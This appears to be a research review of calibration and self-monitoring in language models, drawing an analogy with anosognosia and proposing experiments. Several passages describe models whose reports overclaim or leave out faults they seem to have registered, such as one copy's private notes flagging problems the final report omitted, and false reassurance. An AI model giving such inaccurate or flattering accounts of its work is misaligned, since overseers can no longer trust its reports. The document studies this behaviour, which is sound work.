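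If the models had known about the errors and merely failed to mention them, an instruction to recheck should have corrected at least a few answers, but the row of zeros shows that it corrected none. Although Goel and colleagues describe the pattern as "knowing but not saying", they claim only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. Nobody has shown that these models registered the planted errors, if registering an error means reporting it or behaving differently because of it.

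Extended reasoning did not close the gap either. Detection in Qwen3 4B was unchanged, while accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 28% to 1%. But the replies averaged only about 90 tokens, so the reasoning may have been cut short, and the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

### Doubt during a calculation

Theron studied mistakes that the models made themselves, which is a fairer test. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in 2,017 faulty solutions without seeing the confidence ratings. On a separate set with known errors, it had picked exactly the right step in 85 cases out of 100.

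The models' confidence ratings hardly changed in response to errors. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in its work so far fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models had such drops at under 2% of errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings separated sound from unsound work with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

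Doubt from outside had a large effect, as the earlier comparison of inserted 10% and 95% ratings showed. Theron also added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the rating fell below 50%. With this instruction, an inserted 10% led three of the models to a correct answer in 33% to 39% of cases. A sentence saying that the step contained an error worked only slightly better, at 34% to 43%. The corresponding figures for Mistral 7B were 9% and 14%.

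The number has to be in the right place, because doubt also spoils good work. Suppose an outside monitor inserts 10% whenever it suspects a step. Without the extra instruction, this gains Llama 10.2 percentage points over an inserted 95% when the step is wrong and costs it 13.0 when the step is right. The monitor breaks even if a fraction p of its alarms are correct, where

p × 10.2 = (1 − p) × 13.0

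which gives p = 0.56. For Qwen the figure is 0.36 and for Mistral 0.67. A model that doubted itself at random would usually do more harm than good.

Theron offers three possible reasons why the ratings stay high. One is commitment, meaning that once the model has written a step, it is biased towards continuing as though the step were sound. This fits the belief-updating account best, because the model would have a firm prior in favour of its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models trust an answer more when it appears to be theirs also suggests such a prior. But if commitment prevents the model from evaluating the step at all, it causes a monitoring failure.

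Another possibility is that the models cannot tell valid steps from invalid ones, which would be a simple monitoring failure. Theron doubts this because Phi-4, which is considerably better at mathematics, was no better at rating its steps. But Phi-4 rated almost every step close to 100%, and a constant rating has an AUROC of 0.5 even if the model can tell the steps apart, so its result is not evidence for or against this explanation.

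The remaining explanation is that the model registers uncertainty, for example in the probabilities of its next words, but fails to turn it into a percentage. The work on stated confidence makes such a readout failure quite plausible. Phi-4's flat ratings fit this explanation, and perhaps so does its gain from inserted doubt, which was larger than any other model's.

Theron did not examine those probabilities or show the models their own unfinished solutions in a new conversation with the ratings removed, but says both checks are needed. If models found their mistakes in the new conversation, commitment would be the likely explanation. Until someone runs these checks, "failed to self-monitor" accurately describes the ratings but does not yet establish their cause.

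### A fault in the notes but not in the report

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) argues that a model can register a fault, put it into words and still leave it out of its report. Fukui gave language models four long documents containing sixteen contradictions. In one document, a contract, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration, while another gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Either one model reviewed the whole document, or five copies reviewed separate parts and software combined their reviews. The copies were not told that the document had been divided.

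Nine of ten model configurations found most of the contradictions when one model read everything, missing 21% to 38%. When the reading was split up, the same nine missed 74% to 100%. The assignments had mistakenly used section names from another document, but when Fukui corrected this for two of the documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, detection still fell from 87.5% to 15%.

Most of these misses can be explained simply. A reader who has only one of two contradictory clauses cannot detect the contradiction. This is a monitoring failure in which no feedback arrives, and it still produces overclaiming because the combined report reads as though someone had checked the whole document.

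Fukui's more interesting claim comes from private notes, which the software collected twice during each run by asking every copy about its internal state on a channel separate from its work. In one contract review by Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Yet one copy had privately described the contract as "mutual on the surface" while it "ran one direction underneath", and had listed the sections that together showed this. The closing messages praised the quality of the work and expressed concern about fairness to an absent colleague.

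Fukui argues that this rules out anosognosia, which requires that the patient not recognise the deficit. He proposes anosodiaphoria instead, in which patients acknowledge their disability but seem indifferent to it. On this reading, the model detected the fault but then gave it no weight in its report. He also rejects the explanation that the model was telling someone what they wanted to hear, since there was nobody in the exchange to please. He uses "anosodiaphoria" only to describe behaviour and makes no claim about mechanism or feelings.

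The private note supports a weaker claim. It describes the contract as favouring one party throughout, but a contract can be one-sided without contradicting itself. The note mentions the liability cap, which was part of one of the contradictions, but the passages Fukui quotes do not identify any two clauses that contradict each other. The question may also have prompted the thought, much as OpenAI's model may notice some errors only when it writes its confession.

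Anosodiaphoria fits Fukui's case poorly in another way. According to *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, these patients appear aware of their deficits when they talk about them, but show little concern and act inappropriately. In Fukui's case, the fault appears in the copies' private answers but not in the public report, which looks more like a readout failure. The software may have created that failure, because the copies gave their private answers outside the work that went into the report. Some researchers place anosodiaphoria and anosognosia on a continuum, so the line between not knowing about a deficit and not minding it may be blurred even in patients.

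The evidence is also thin. Fukui presents three transcripts, chosen from runs in which the model missed all four contradictions, though he has released the rest. He tried to measure how often models give false reassurance, but only 17% to 50% of the cases his automated judge flagged were genuine, depending on the prompt. Searching for phrases such as "resolved" could not separate false reassurance from ordinary agreement. He declines to use human raters because he worries they might share the blind spot. That worry is reasonable, but without human raters his interpretation has no independent check, and the frequency of the behaviour is unknown.

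One of Fukui's countable results bears more directly on readout. Across five successive Anthropic configurations, missed contradictions in the split reviews fell from 94% to 74%, while false alarms on clean documents rose from 1 in 96 to 9 in 96. He interprets this as a lower threshold for reporting faults rather than a better ability to find them. The numbers are small, but such a threshold would be another reason a model might not mention a fault it had registered, similar to the raised threshold that Preston and Newport propose for patients.

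### Readout failure in models and patients

Readout failure, a third possibility, probably accounts for some overclaiming. The evidence is strongest for short questions. On these, a model's stated confidence can be nearly useless even though internal measures from the same model are informative, and training can teach the model to express part of that information. The evidence is much weaker for longer tasks. Izawa and colleagues' trace is not a sign of error, Goel and colleagues' probes may have read a state that the models never used, and Theron's results are compatible with all three explanations. Monitoring failure is still the simplest explanation for many errors made during a long task.

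Theories of anosognosia allow for a signal that fails to reach what a person says, although the best-developed ones concern memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. The review *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* describes Daniel Schacter's proposal that separate modules for each mental function feed a single conscious awareness system. If one module loses its connection to that system, the person becomes unaware of problems with that function alone. If the awareness system itself is damaged, the person becomes unaware of problems across functions. A model that states 0.87 under every condition looks more like the second case.

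*The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* (Daini, 2019) suggests that right-hemisphere damage in stroke patients can cut off an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, the system thought to put a person's actions into a coherent story. The interpreter would keep producing fluent answers without the information it needed, which would explain why patients sound so sure.

Some patients act as if they knew about the paralysis they deny, and there is also some experimental evidence that they have this knowledge. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patients with anosognosia responded to targets more slowly than healthy people when words related to paralysis appeared as distractions, but not when the words were neutral. The words related to paralysis evidently meant something to the patients, but this does not prove that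 they had registered a failed movement, because people who have heard about their paralysis from doctors every day might react to the words anyway.

A later version of Schacter's theory, the Cognitive Awareness Model, adds a comparator that compares the outcome of an action with the person's beliefs about their abilities. The two reviews that describe the model order its stages differently. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* puts awareness of the outcome first, followed by the comparison and any change of belief. *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* puts the comparison first, and a mismatch then goes to the awareness system.

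The order matters for models too. If beliefs change only after awareness, a readout failure should also stop a model from learning about its own limits. If the comparison comes before awareness, a model could keep reporting success while its forecasts and choices became more cautious.

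## Whether known failures change a model's estimate of its ability

If a model is told that its program was wrong and still expects to do just as well next time, a missing failure signal can hardly be the reason. Barkan and colleagues gave models this kind of feedback in an experiment with nine paid programming jobs, published in December 2025. They also ran one experiment in which models made forecasts with no results to learn from, and another in which models judged their own progress through a long task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

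### Forecasts without feedback

The researchers asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The prompt warned that failing later would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate. Most generally gave higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't, so their discrimination was better than chance.

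More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than less capable ones. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and also seemed to discriminate better, although most Claude models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before forecasting. Models that normally reason first might therefore forecast better in ordinary use. These forecasts measure a model's initial belief about its ability, which could be too high under either account.

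### Nine jobs with announced results

For the paid jobs, the researchers found 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced some of these tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine jobs, each ending in success or failure, can produce 512 different sequences. The researchers used each sequence once, choosing a random solved task for each success and a random failed task for each failure. Every model could therefore do half of the jobs, and earlier results didn't help predict the next one beyond that overall rate.

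After each accepted job, the model received a message stating its total profit and whether the code was correct. The instructions said that a failure "indicates that you were overconfident".

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, barely changed its average forecast or the share of jobs it accepted between the first job and the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets. Every model's average forecast stayed above 0.5.

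Sonnet 3.5 must have made the profit by making better use of information it already had, keeping the jobs it rated highly and declining the rest. Caution alone wouldn't have been enough, because a model that declined jobs at random would still fail half of the remaining jobs on average and only break even. Sonnet 3.5's forecasts also distinguished successes from failures no better at the ninth job than at the first.

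### How much should eight results change a forecast?

A forecast above 0.5 after eight results doesn't prove that a model updates badly. Suppose an ideal learner starts at 0.8 and holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier jobs, eight of them successful. The rule for combining that belief with new results is

revised forecast = (prior weight × prior forecast + successes) / (prior weight + number of results)

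After four successes and four failures, the forecast is (10 × 0.8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 0.67. The learner has done everything right and is still overconfident. How far it should move depends on the weight of the prior:

| Prior weight, in imaginary past jobs | Forecast after four successes and four failures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 232 | 0.79 |

Models that turn down jobs also have less reason to change their estimates, because they learn the results only of jobs they accept. A learner that accepted five of the first eight jobs and solved three of those five should lower its estimate from 0.8 to (8 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.73. So a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could be close to what its evidence warranted.

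Near-zero change is harder to justify. A learner would need a prior as strong as evidence from more than 200 jobs for its estimate to move by only 0.01. Someone who had watched a model solve 80% of 232 similar jobs could reasonably change their estimate that little after four failures, but GPT-4.1 had no such record on these tasks. The prompt also warned that some of the jobs were very challenging, which should have made the model rely less on any general impression of its programming ability.

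GPT-4.1 had to state its forecast and its decision immediately, without reasoning, so it had no chance to add up its results. It may have registered every failure but failed to combine them. That would still be a fault in updating, but letting the model reason first might fix it. Barkan and colleagues didn't ask the model how many jobs it had failed, so its retrospective estimate is unknown.

### Choices that change more than forecasts

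Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts. Barkan and colleagues' explanation is risk aversion, which they measured by finding the forecast at which each model switched from declining to accepting. An agent that cares only about average profit should switch at 0.5, and a cautious one higher. If u(w) is the value the agent places on a total profit of w dollars, then at its switching point p it is indifferent between taking the job and leaving it:

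p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale of u is arbitrary, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose a model with no profit yet switches at 0.8. Then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. By this measure, all the models were risk averse at every level of profit.

A decision threshold can account for the whole gap between a model's choices and its forecasts. If a model says yes only when its forecast is above 0.8, and most of its forecasts fall from 0.85 to 0.75, this small change in belief turns nearly every yes into a no. We then don't need to suppose that the model privately holds a lower estimate than the one it states.

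But the prompt told models to decline any job on which they weren't confident, and to be more judicious after a failure. A model that followed these instructions would look risk averse. The model may also have learned to discount its own estimates. If jobs it rates 0.8 keep failing half the time and it can't easily change its ratings, it would be sensible to start accepting only jobs rated at least 0.9. Such a model would have learned something about its ability, but the change would show in its choices instead of its forecasts. Comparing the switching point early and late in the sequence, at the same profit, would test this. The researchers pooled early and late jobs, so their analysis could not reveal a shift.

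Later work gives some support for a stable link between belief and choice. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), models read about a drone flight, a patient in triage or an investment, stated how risky the situation was and chose what to do. Most made similar decisions for similar beliefs across repeated trials, although Grok 4, a 2025 model, was less consistent. This does not test whether the link holds after repeated failures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A stated forecast may therefore partly measure willingness to go ahead, so it is risky to assume that the forecast is the model's belief and that the choice follows from it. The method in *Causal Evidence that Language Models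 use Confidence to Drive Behavior* could help, because it tells the model at what confidence to decline and varies that threshold, so the model's own caution matters less.

### When nobody announces the failure

In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, the models had to notice for themselves when their work was going badly. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and forecast their chance of success after every call. Success meant passing a set of tests that the models couldn't see.

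All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail, so their discrimination between the two improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. The models could use extended reasoning this time, but it did not help.

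A forecaster who trusts their own forecasts should expect them to stay the same on average, because some problems will go better than expected and others worse. If the average rises over hundreds of problems, the forecaster either started too low or reads too much into signs of progress. These models had started too high, which suggests they read too much into signs of progress. The mistake could be in monitoring, because a model that sees its own tests pass has no sign of what the hidden tests will find. It could also be in updating, if the model saw warning signs but gave more weight to encouraging ones. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, but several Sonnet models were much better at telling their successes from their failures when asked to reflect on the work they had just submitted, so some of the relevant information was evidently available to them.

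Without feedback, a model can estimate its performance less accurately after the work than before it. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots guess what 20 rough sketches depicted and, in a later study, answer 22 obscure trivia questions. The figures are average numbers of correct answers. The sketch results come from models available in mid-2024, and the trivia results come from models available in early 2025.

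| Task | Participant | Forecast | Actual | Retrospective estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
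| 22 questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini's forecast on the sketch task may have been more reasonable than its later estimate. Before forecasting, every participant guessed five practice sketches and learned the right answers. Given how it did later, Gemini probably got nearly all five wrong. An ideal learner that started with an expected success rate of 0.8, weighted as if it came from ten sketches, would respond to five failures by lowering that rate to 8/15, or between 10 and 11 out of 20. Gemini's estimate then rose by more than four during a round in which it got almost everything wrong and received no corrections.

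Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, states that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That is true of the sketch task, but on the trivia questions both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores after they answered, while people's average estimate moved further away.

Newer agents lose confidence as they work, but not in a useful way. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 long programming tasks. For each task, separate copies of the model estimated its chance of success from the task description, the record of the work so far, and the finished code. The copies could read files but not run anything.

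| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The models' estimates fell about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed, so the fall is weak evidence that they were noticing failure. Claude's estimates fell by 0.46 on the tasks it solved and by 0.38 on those it failed. Copies of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude that saw the finished code were about as confident as copies that had seen only the task, while copies of Gemini regained only about a third of the lost confidence. In one case, a copy that had read only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, while another copy,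 shown plausible-looking code that did not work, gave 82%.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the copies to look for bugs in the finished code before giving an estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex then lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for working code (0.11) as for broken code (0.12), so it became more pessimistic without getting better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered theirs more for broken code: Gemini by 0.18, compared with 0.05 for working code, and Claude by 0.16, compared with 0.08. Neither difference was statistically significant with only 100 tasks, but they suggest that a copy could notice some of the errors if it looked for them.

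An agent's confidence may be most informative at the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examines agents that search for information over many steps and often abandon one line of search for another. Early drops in confidence did not predict failure. But at the final step, confidence was 15 percentage points above its earlier average when the answer was right and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. Restarting after a low-confidence finish also worked better than intervening midway.

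### Too much revision under criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a July 2025 study, advice against a model's first answer moved its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount when the model could not see that answer. This is evidence against the view that models simply cling to high opinions of themselves, because criticism should then have little effect on them.

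The model, usually Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice from a supposed second model of stated accuracy. If Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Gemma's confidence should fall, but it should keep its answer. A revision 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to 0.37, and it would switch. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma abandoned it in 85% of the trials with opposing advice.

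When Gemma could see its own answer, the figure was only 39%. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.21, although it contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Gemma was also not just copying what it saw. In an easy test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer about three quarters of the time.

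Gemma was therefore biased towards its own answer when that answer was visible, but also towards whoever disagreed with it. GPT-4o, from 2024, showed both biases too. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may teach models to defer, but they note that deference should also make models overreact to agreement, which Gemma hardly did.

### Learning from a record of results

A written record of past results can make a model's confidence more accurate, though the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 and 2025 play 50 rounds of a quiz, stating their confidence each time. An answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. The researchers then placed the record of the game, with a running verdict such as "overconfident", before new questions from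 other tests. In some conditions, they also told the model to reason step by step.

| Condition | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Adding reasoning and the record together reduced it by 58%, but most of that came from reasoning, which made the models better at the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from solving 13% of a set of maths word problems to 85%. A model that had always claimed to be nearly certain would become much better calibrated without changing its claims. Adding the record reduced the error by only about 0.03, with or without reasoning.

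The models also seem to have treated the record as a reminder to be careful rather than as data. Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty, and a hundred rounds made Llama's calibration worse on one test. An ideal learner should change its estimate more after a hundred results than after ten, though a larger change is not always better here, because Fang and colleagues drew the quiz from questions designed to mislead.

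Changing the scoring rule also made little difference. The researchers tried a second rule, under which a model gained or lost the same amount at a given confidence, and calibration differed by only 0.011 on average. The second rule doesn't reward honest confidence, although the researchers say both rules do. Under it, a model that is 60% sure would score highest on average by claiming to be as certain as the rules allow. If the models had been learning from their scores, they should have learned to report their confidence very differently under the two rules.

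Nobody seems to have repeated the nine-job experiment on models released in 2026. The closest equivalent is *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in sessions of 50 questions from 20 academic subjects. Simulated users responded to each answer, sometimes accepting wrong ones or leaving it unclear what they thought. The model then read the history and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

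When the researchers gave the models their scores by subject, all 18 repeated them perfectly. Estimates from the history of user responses were much less accurate, and for 15 of the 18 models they were worse than estimates made with no history. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 14 percentage points without the history to 16 with it, and Opus 4.7's rose from 26 to 29.

The poor feedback explains much of this. In a separate test, three models received a correct label for every answer. GPT-5.5's average error was 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was half a point, although the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still missed by 16. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, GPT-5.5's error rose to 28 points, roughly the error expected from treating every label as correct. So at least some recent models can turn an accurate list of failures into an accurate estimate, and they very likely register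 the failures when they read such a list.

However, these were estimates of how the model had done on questions it had already answered. They correspond to a patient's judgment of an attempt that has just ended, which can be accurate even when the patient's next prediction is still too high. A record of past results also doesn't always help much with prediction. When Yin and colleagues used tallies from four questions in each subject to predict the next four, the tallies beat a single overall average in only two of six cases.

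Training on past outcomes has a larger effect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers rewarded it when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without any loss of ability. It could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one, so it had learned more about its limits than about how to notice a mistake in progress.

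### Can a firm prior explain both stubbornness and over-revision?

A firm belief in its own ability would explain why GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts. Such a belief can't explain Gemma's reaction to criticism, because the calculation of the ideal revision already starts from Gemma's own confidence. An unusually firm prior should make a model revise by less than the advice warrants, but Gemma revised by far more.

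A model's belief about its general ability is different from its belief about a single answer, though. It could be very sure that it is good at programming and much less sure of the latitude of one city. It would then give up individual answers too readily but keep its high estimate of its ability, like the patients who admitted that an attempt had failed but soon forecast success again. Two priors of different strength could produce both results, at least if something else, such as a habit of deference, led the model to give criticism too much weight.

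Even this version is doubtful, because estimates of ability move easily for reasons that have little to do with success. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 0.17 based on three quarters of the work and at 0.61 based on the finished code. This version requires GPT-4.1 to hold a firm belief about its ability, and a firm belief should not change that much. However, GPT-4.1 is a different model, and nobody has tested its forecasts in the same way.

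Some models may have a habitual confidence level rather than a firm belief about their ability. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, stated much the same confidence whether questions were easy or hard, and suggest that the models fall back on a "standard" level. Such a habit makes a model overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Opus 4.7 fits the pattern of underconfidence on easy tasks. It answered 90% of Yin and colleagues' questions correctly but, without a history, underestimated its accuracy by about 22 points on average.

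A forecast given out of habit would hardly change after a failure, whatever the model had learned from it, so forecasts alone can make a model look less responsive to failure than it is. This may partly explain the results for Sonnet 3.5, whose choices improved while its stated chances of success lagged behind. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4.1, because its choices didn't change either.

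## Experiments that would tell the two accounts apart

Barkan and colleagues measured how announced failures changed models' forecasts, and Theron measured whether models noticed their own mistakes. An experiment that took both measurements in the same run could distinguish the two accounts. Most of it would need no access to a model's internals.

### The core design

A model forecasts how many of ten programming tasks it will solve, attempts them, estimates how many it solved, and then forecasts its score on ten more tasks of the same kind. This order of questions comes from Kirsch and colleagues' experiment with stroke patients. The tasks should be hard enough that the model solves about four of the ten. The second ten tasks should be new, because the model could do better on the old ones just by correcting its first answers. The model should also be free to reason before the second forecast,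 so that an error in adding up its results isn't mistaken for a failure to learn from them.

The researcher varies whether the model gets feedback and whose score it forecasts. In half the runs, nobody tells the model how it did, so it has to notice its own failures. In the other half, a test program reports the result of every attempt. The model either forecasts its own score or reads another system's attempts and forecasts that system's score.

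Ideally, the "other system" is the same model under a different name, and its attempts come from an earlier run, so that only the label differs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with single answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Gemma 3 12B's bias towards its own first answer disappeared when they said that another model had given it, so a label can evidently change how a model treats the same text. Attempting a task also differs from reading about it, so some runs should show the model a log of its own attempts, correctly labelled.

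The table gives the predicted change in the forecast after a run with many failures.

| Fault | Own ability, must notice | Own ability, told | Other system, must notice | Other system, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Little | Normal | Little, or normal if only self-monitoring is faulty | Normal |
| Updating beliefs about itself | Little | Little | Normal | Normal |
| Updating beliefs in general | Little | Little | Little | Little |

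The riddle experiment suggested a general updating fault in patients. The monitoring-failure account does not firmly predict whether a model would notice another system's unannounced failures, because the model might miss them for the same reason it misses its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It compared how well models predicted their own correctness and other models', and found no consistent advantage for either.

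*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of behaviour. Models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted themselves no better than they predicted another model from its record. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models better than they predicted themselves (average correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). So if a model revises its forecasts about itself differently from its forecasts about another system, special knowledge of itself is unlikely to be the reason.

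### Invented results and the gain

The numbers in the next table are invented. In every condition, the model's first forecast is 0.90 and the true success rate is 0.40. Each cell gives the retrospective estimate, then the revised forecast, then the gain.

| Fault | Own, must notice | Own, told | Other, must notice | Other, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.86, 0.88, gain 0.5 | 0.40, 0.65, gain 0.5 | 0.86, 0.88, gain 0.5 | 0.40, 0.65, gain 0.5 |
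| Updating beliefs about itself | 0.50, 0.86, gain 0.1 | 0.40, 0.85, gain 0.1 | 0.50, 0.70, gain 0.5 | 0.40, 0.65, gain 0.5 |
| Updating beliefs in general | 0.50, 0.86, gain 0.1 | 0.40, 0.85, gain 0.1 | 0.50, 0.86, gain 0.1 | 0.40, 0.85, gain 0.1 |

The gain is the revision divided by the registered error. When a model with a monitoring fault must detect its own failures, the registered error is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 and the revision is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so the gain is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. When the same model is told about its failures, the registered error is 0.50 and the revision is 0.25, so the gain is still 0.5. A model with an updating fault has the same registered error of 0.50 when told, but its revision is only 0.05, so its gain is 0.1.

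If the researcher recorded only forecasts, and only in runs where the model has to notice its own failures, the forecasts would be 0.88 for the monitoring fault and 0.86 for either updating fault, which are practically the same. When the model is told about its failures, the forecasts are 0.65 for the monitoring fault and 0.85 for either updating fault. A model with both faults would also forecast about 0.85 when told, but its poor retrospective estimates in the other runs would reveal the monitoring fault.

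The gain is unreliable when the registered error is small. If the forecast of 0.88 had come out as 0.86 by chance, the gain would have doubled to 1. Researchers should therefore calculate the gain from averages over many runs. When the registered error is close to zero, they should rely on the size of the revision instead.

Asking a model how many tasks it solved may also make it notice failures it would otherwise have missed. Leaving this question out of a random half of the runs would show whether asking it affects the model's next forecast.

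### How many runs?

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 between the average revisions in two conditions. If revisions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.1² = 98

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Four conditions would need 392 runs. The standard deviation is a guess, and an estimate from a pilot study should replace it. If it were 0.35, each condition would need 192 runs.

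The hypothetical difference between 0.25 and 0.05 is much larger and would need only about 25 runs per condition. Testing whether an announcement matters more for the model's own ability than for another system's means comparing two differences, which is noisier. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between those differences takes 196 runs per condition.

Each run within a condition needs its own tasks, since 98 runs of the same ten tasks would provide little evidence about other tasks. Every condition can use the same task sets, which reduces the number needed. If revisions for the same set correlate at 0.5 between conditions, 49 sets are enough to compare two conditions, instead of 98.

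### Four further tests

The core design cannot show why a model updates too little or whether a particular internal signal is responsible, but four additions would help.

| Test | Monitoring failure predicts | Updating failure predicts | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the internal error signal | The next forecast falls | The model admits more failures, but the next forecast hardly moves | Needed |
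| Give more failures, or more reliable feedback | Revision grows once the model is told | Revision grows slowly or not at all | Not needed |
| Ask about the same task and about general ability | Both forecasts fall once the model is told | General ability hardly moves, even if the other forecast falls | Not needed |
| Remove a tool or damage the model | Claims persist until someone points out the deficit | The model reports the deficit and still forecasts success | Needed only for damage |

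### Changing the error signal

Researchers have to find a signal before they can strengthen or suppress it. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a candidate in Qwen3-8B, a direction in the activations that seems to reflect whether the model is on the right track. After a mathematics problem, the activations scored higher on this direction for the reply "yes" than for "no" when the question was whether the answer was correct. The pattern reversed when the question was whether the answer was incorrect, so the direction does not merely track agreement. In code, the score was lower after a planted bug than at the same point in the correct version.

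Altering such a signal can have large effects. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* derived a direction in activation space from 25 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered with high confidence and 25 that it had answered with low confidence. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction should reflect confidence rather than accuracy. Shifting the activations from one extreme of this direction to the other cut the share of questions Gemma declined from 66.5% to 7.0%.

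The study attributes 67% of this effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks because the confidence measure includes the probability of the "decline" option, which is almost the decision itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found a related problem in Gemma 4 31B. Steering the model towards low stated confidence made it decline more often, even though the researchers had removed the part of the steering direction that overlapped with the answer's probability. The direction for this decision was also nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness. An intervention can therefore make a model less likely to commit to an answer without giving it any information about an error.

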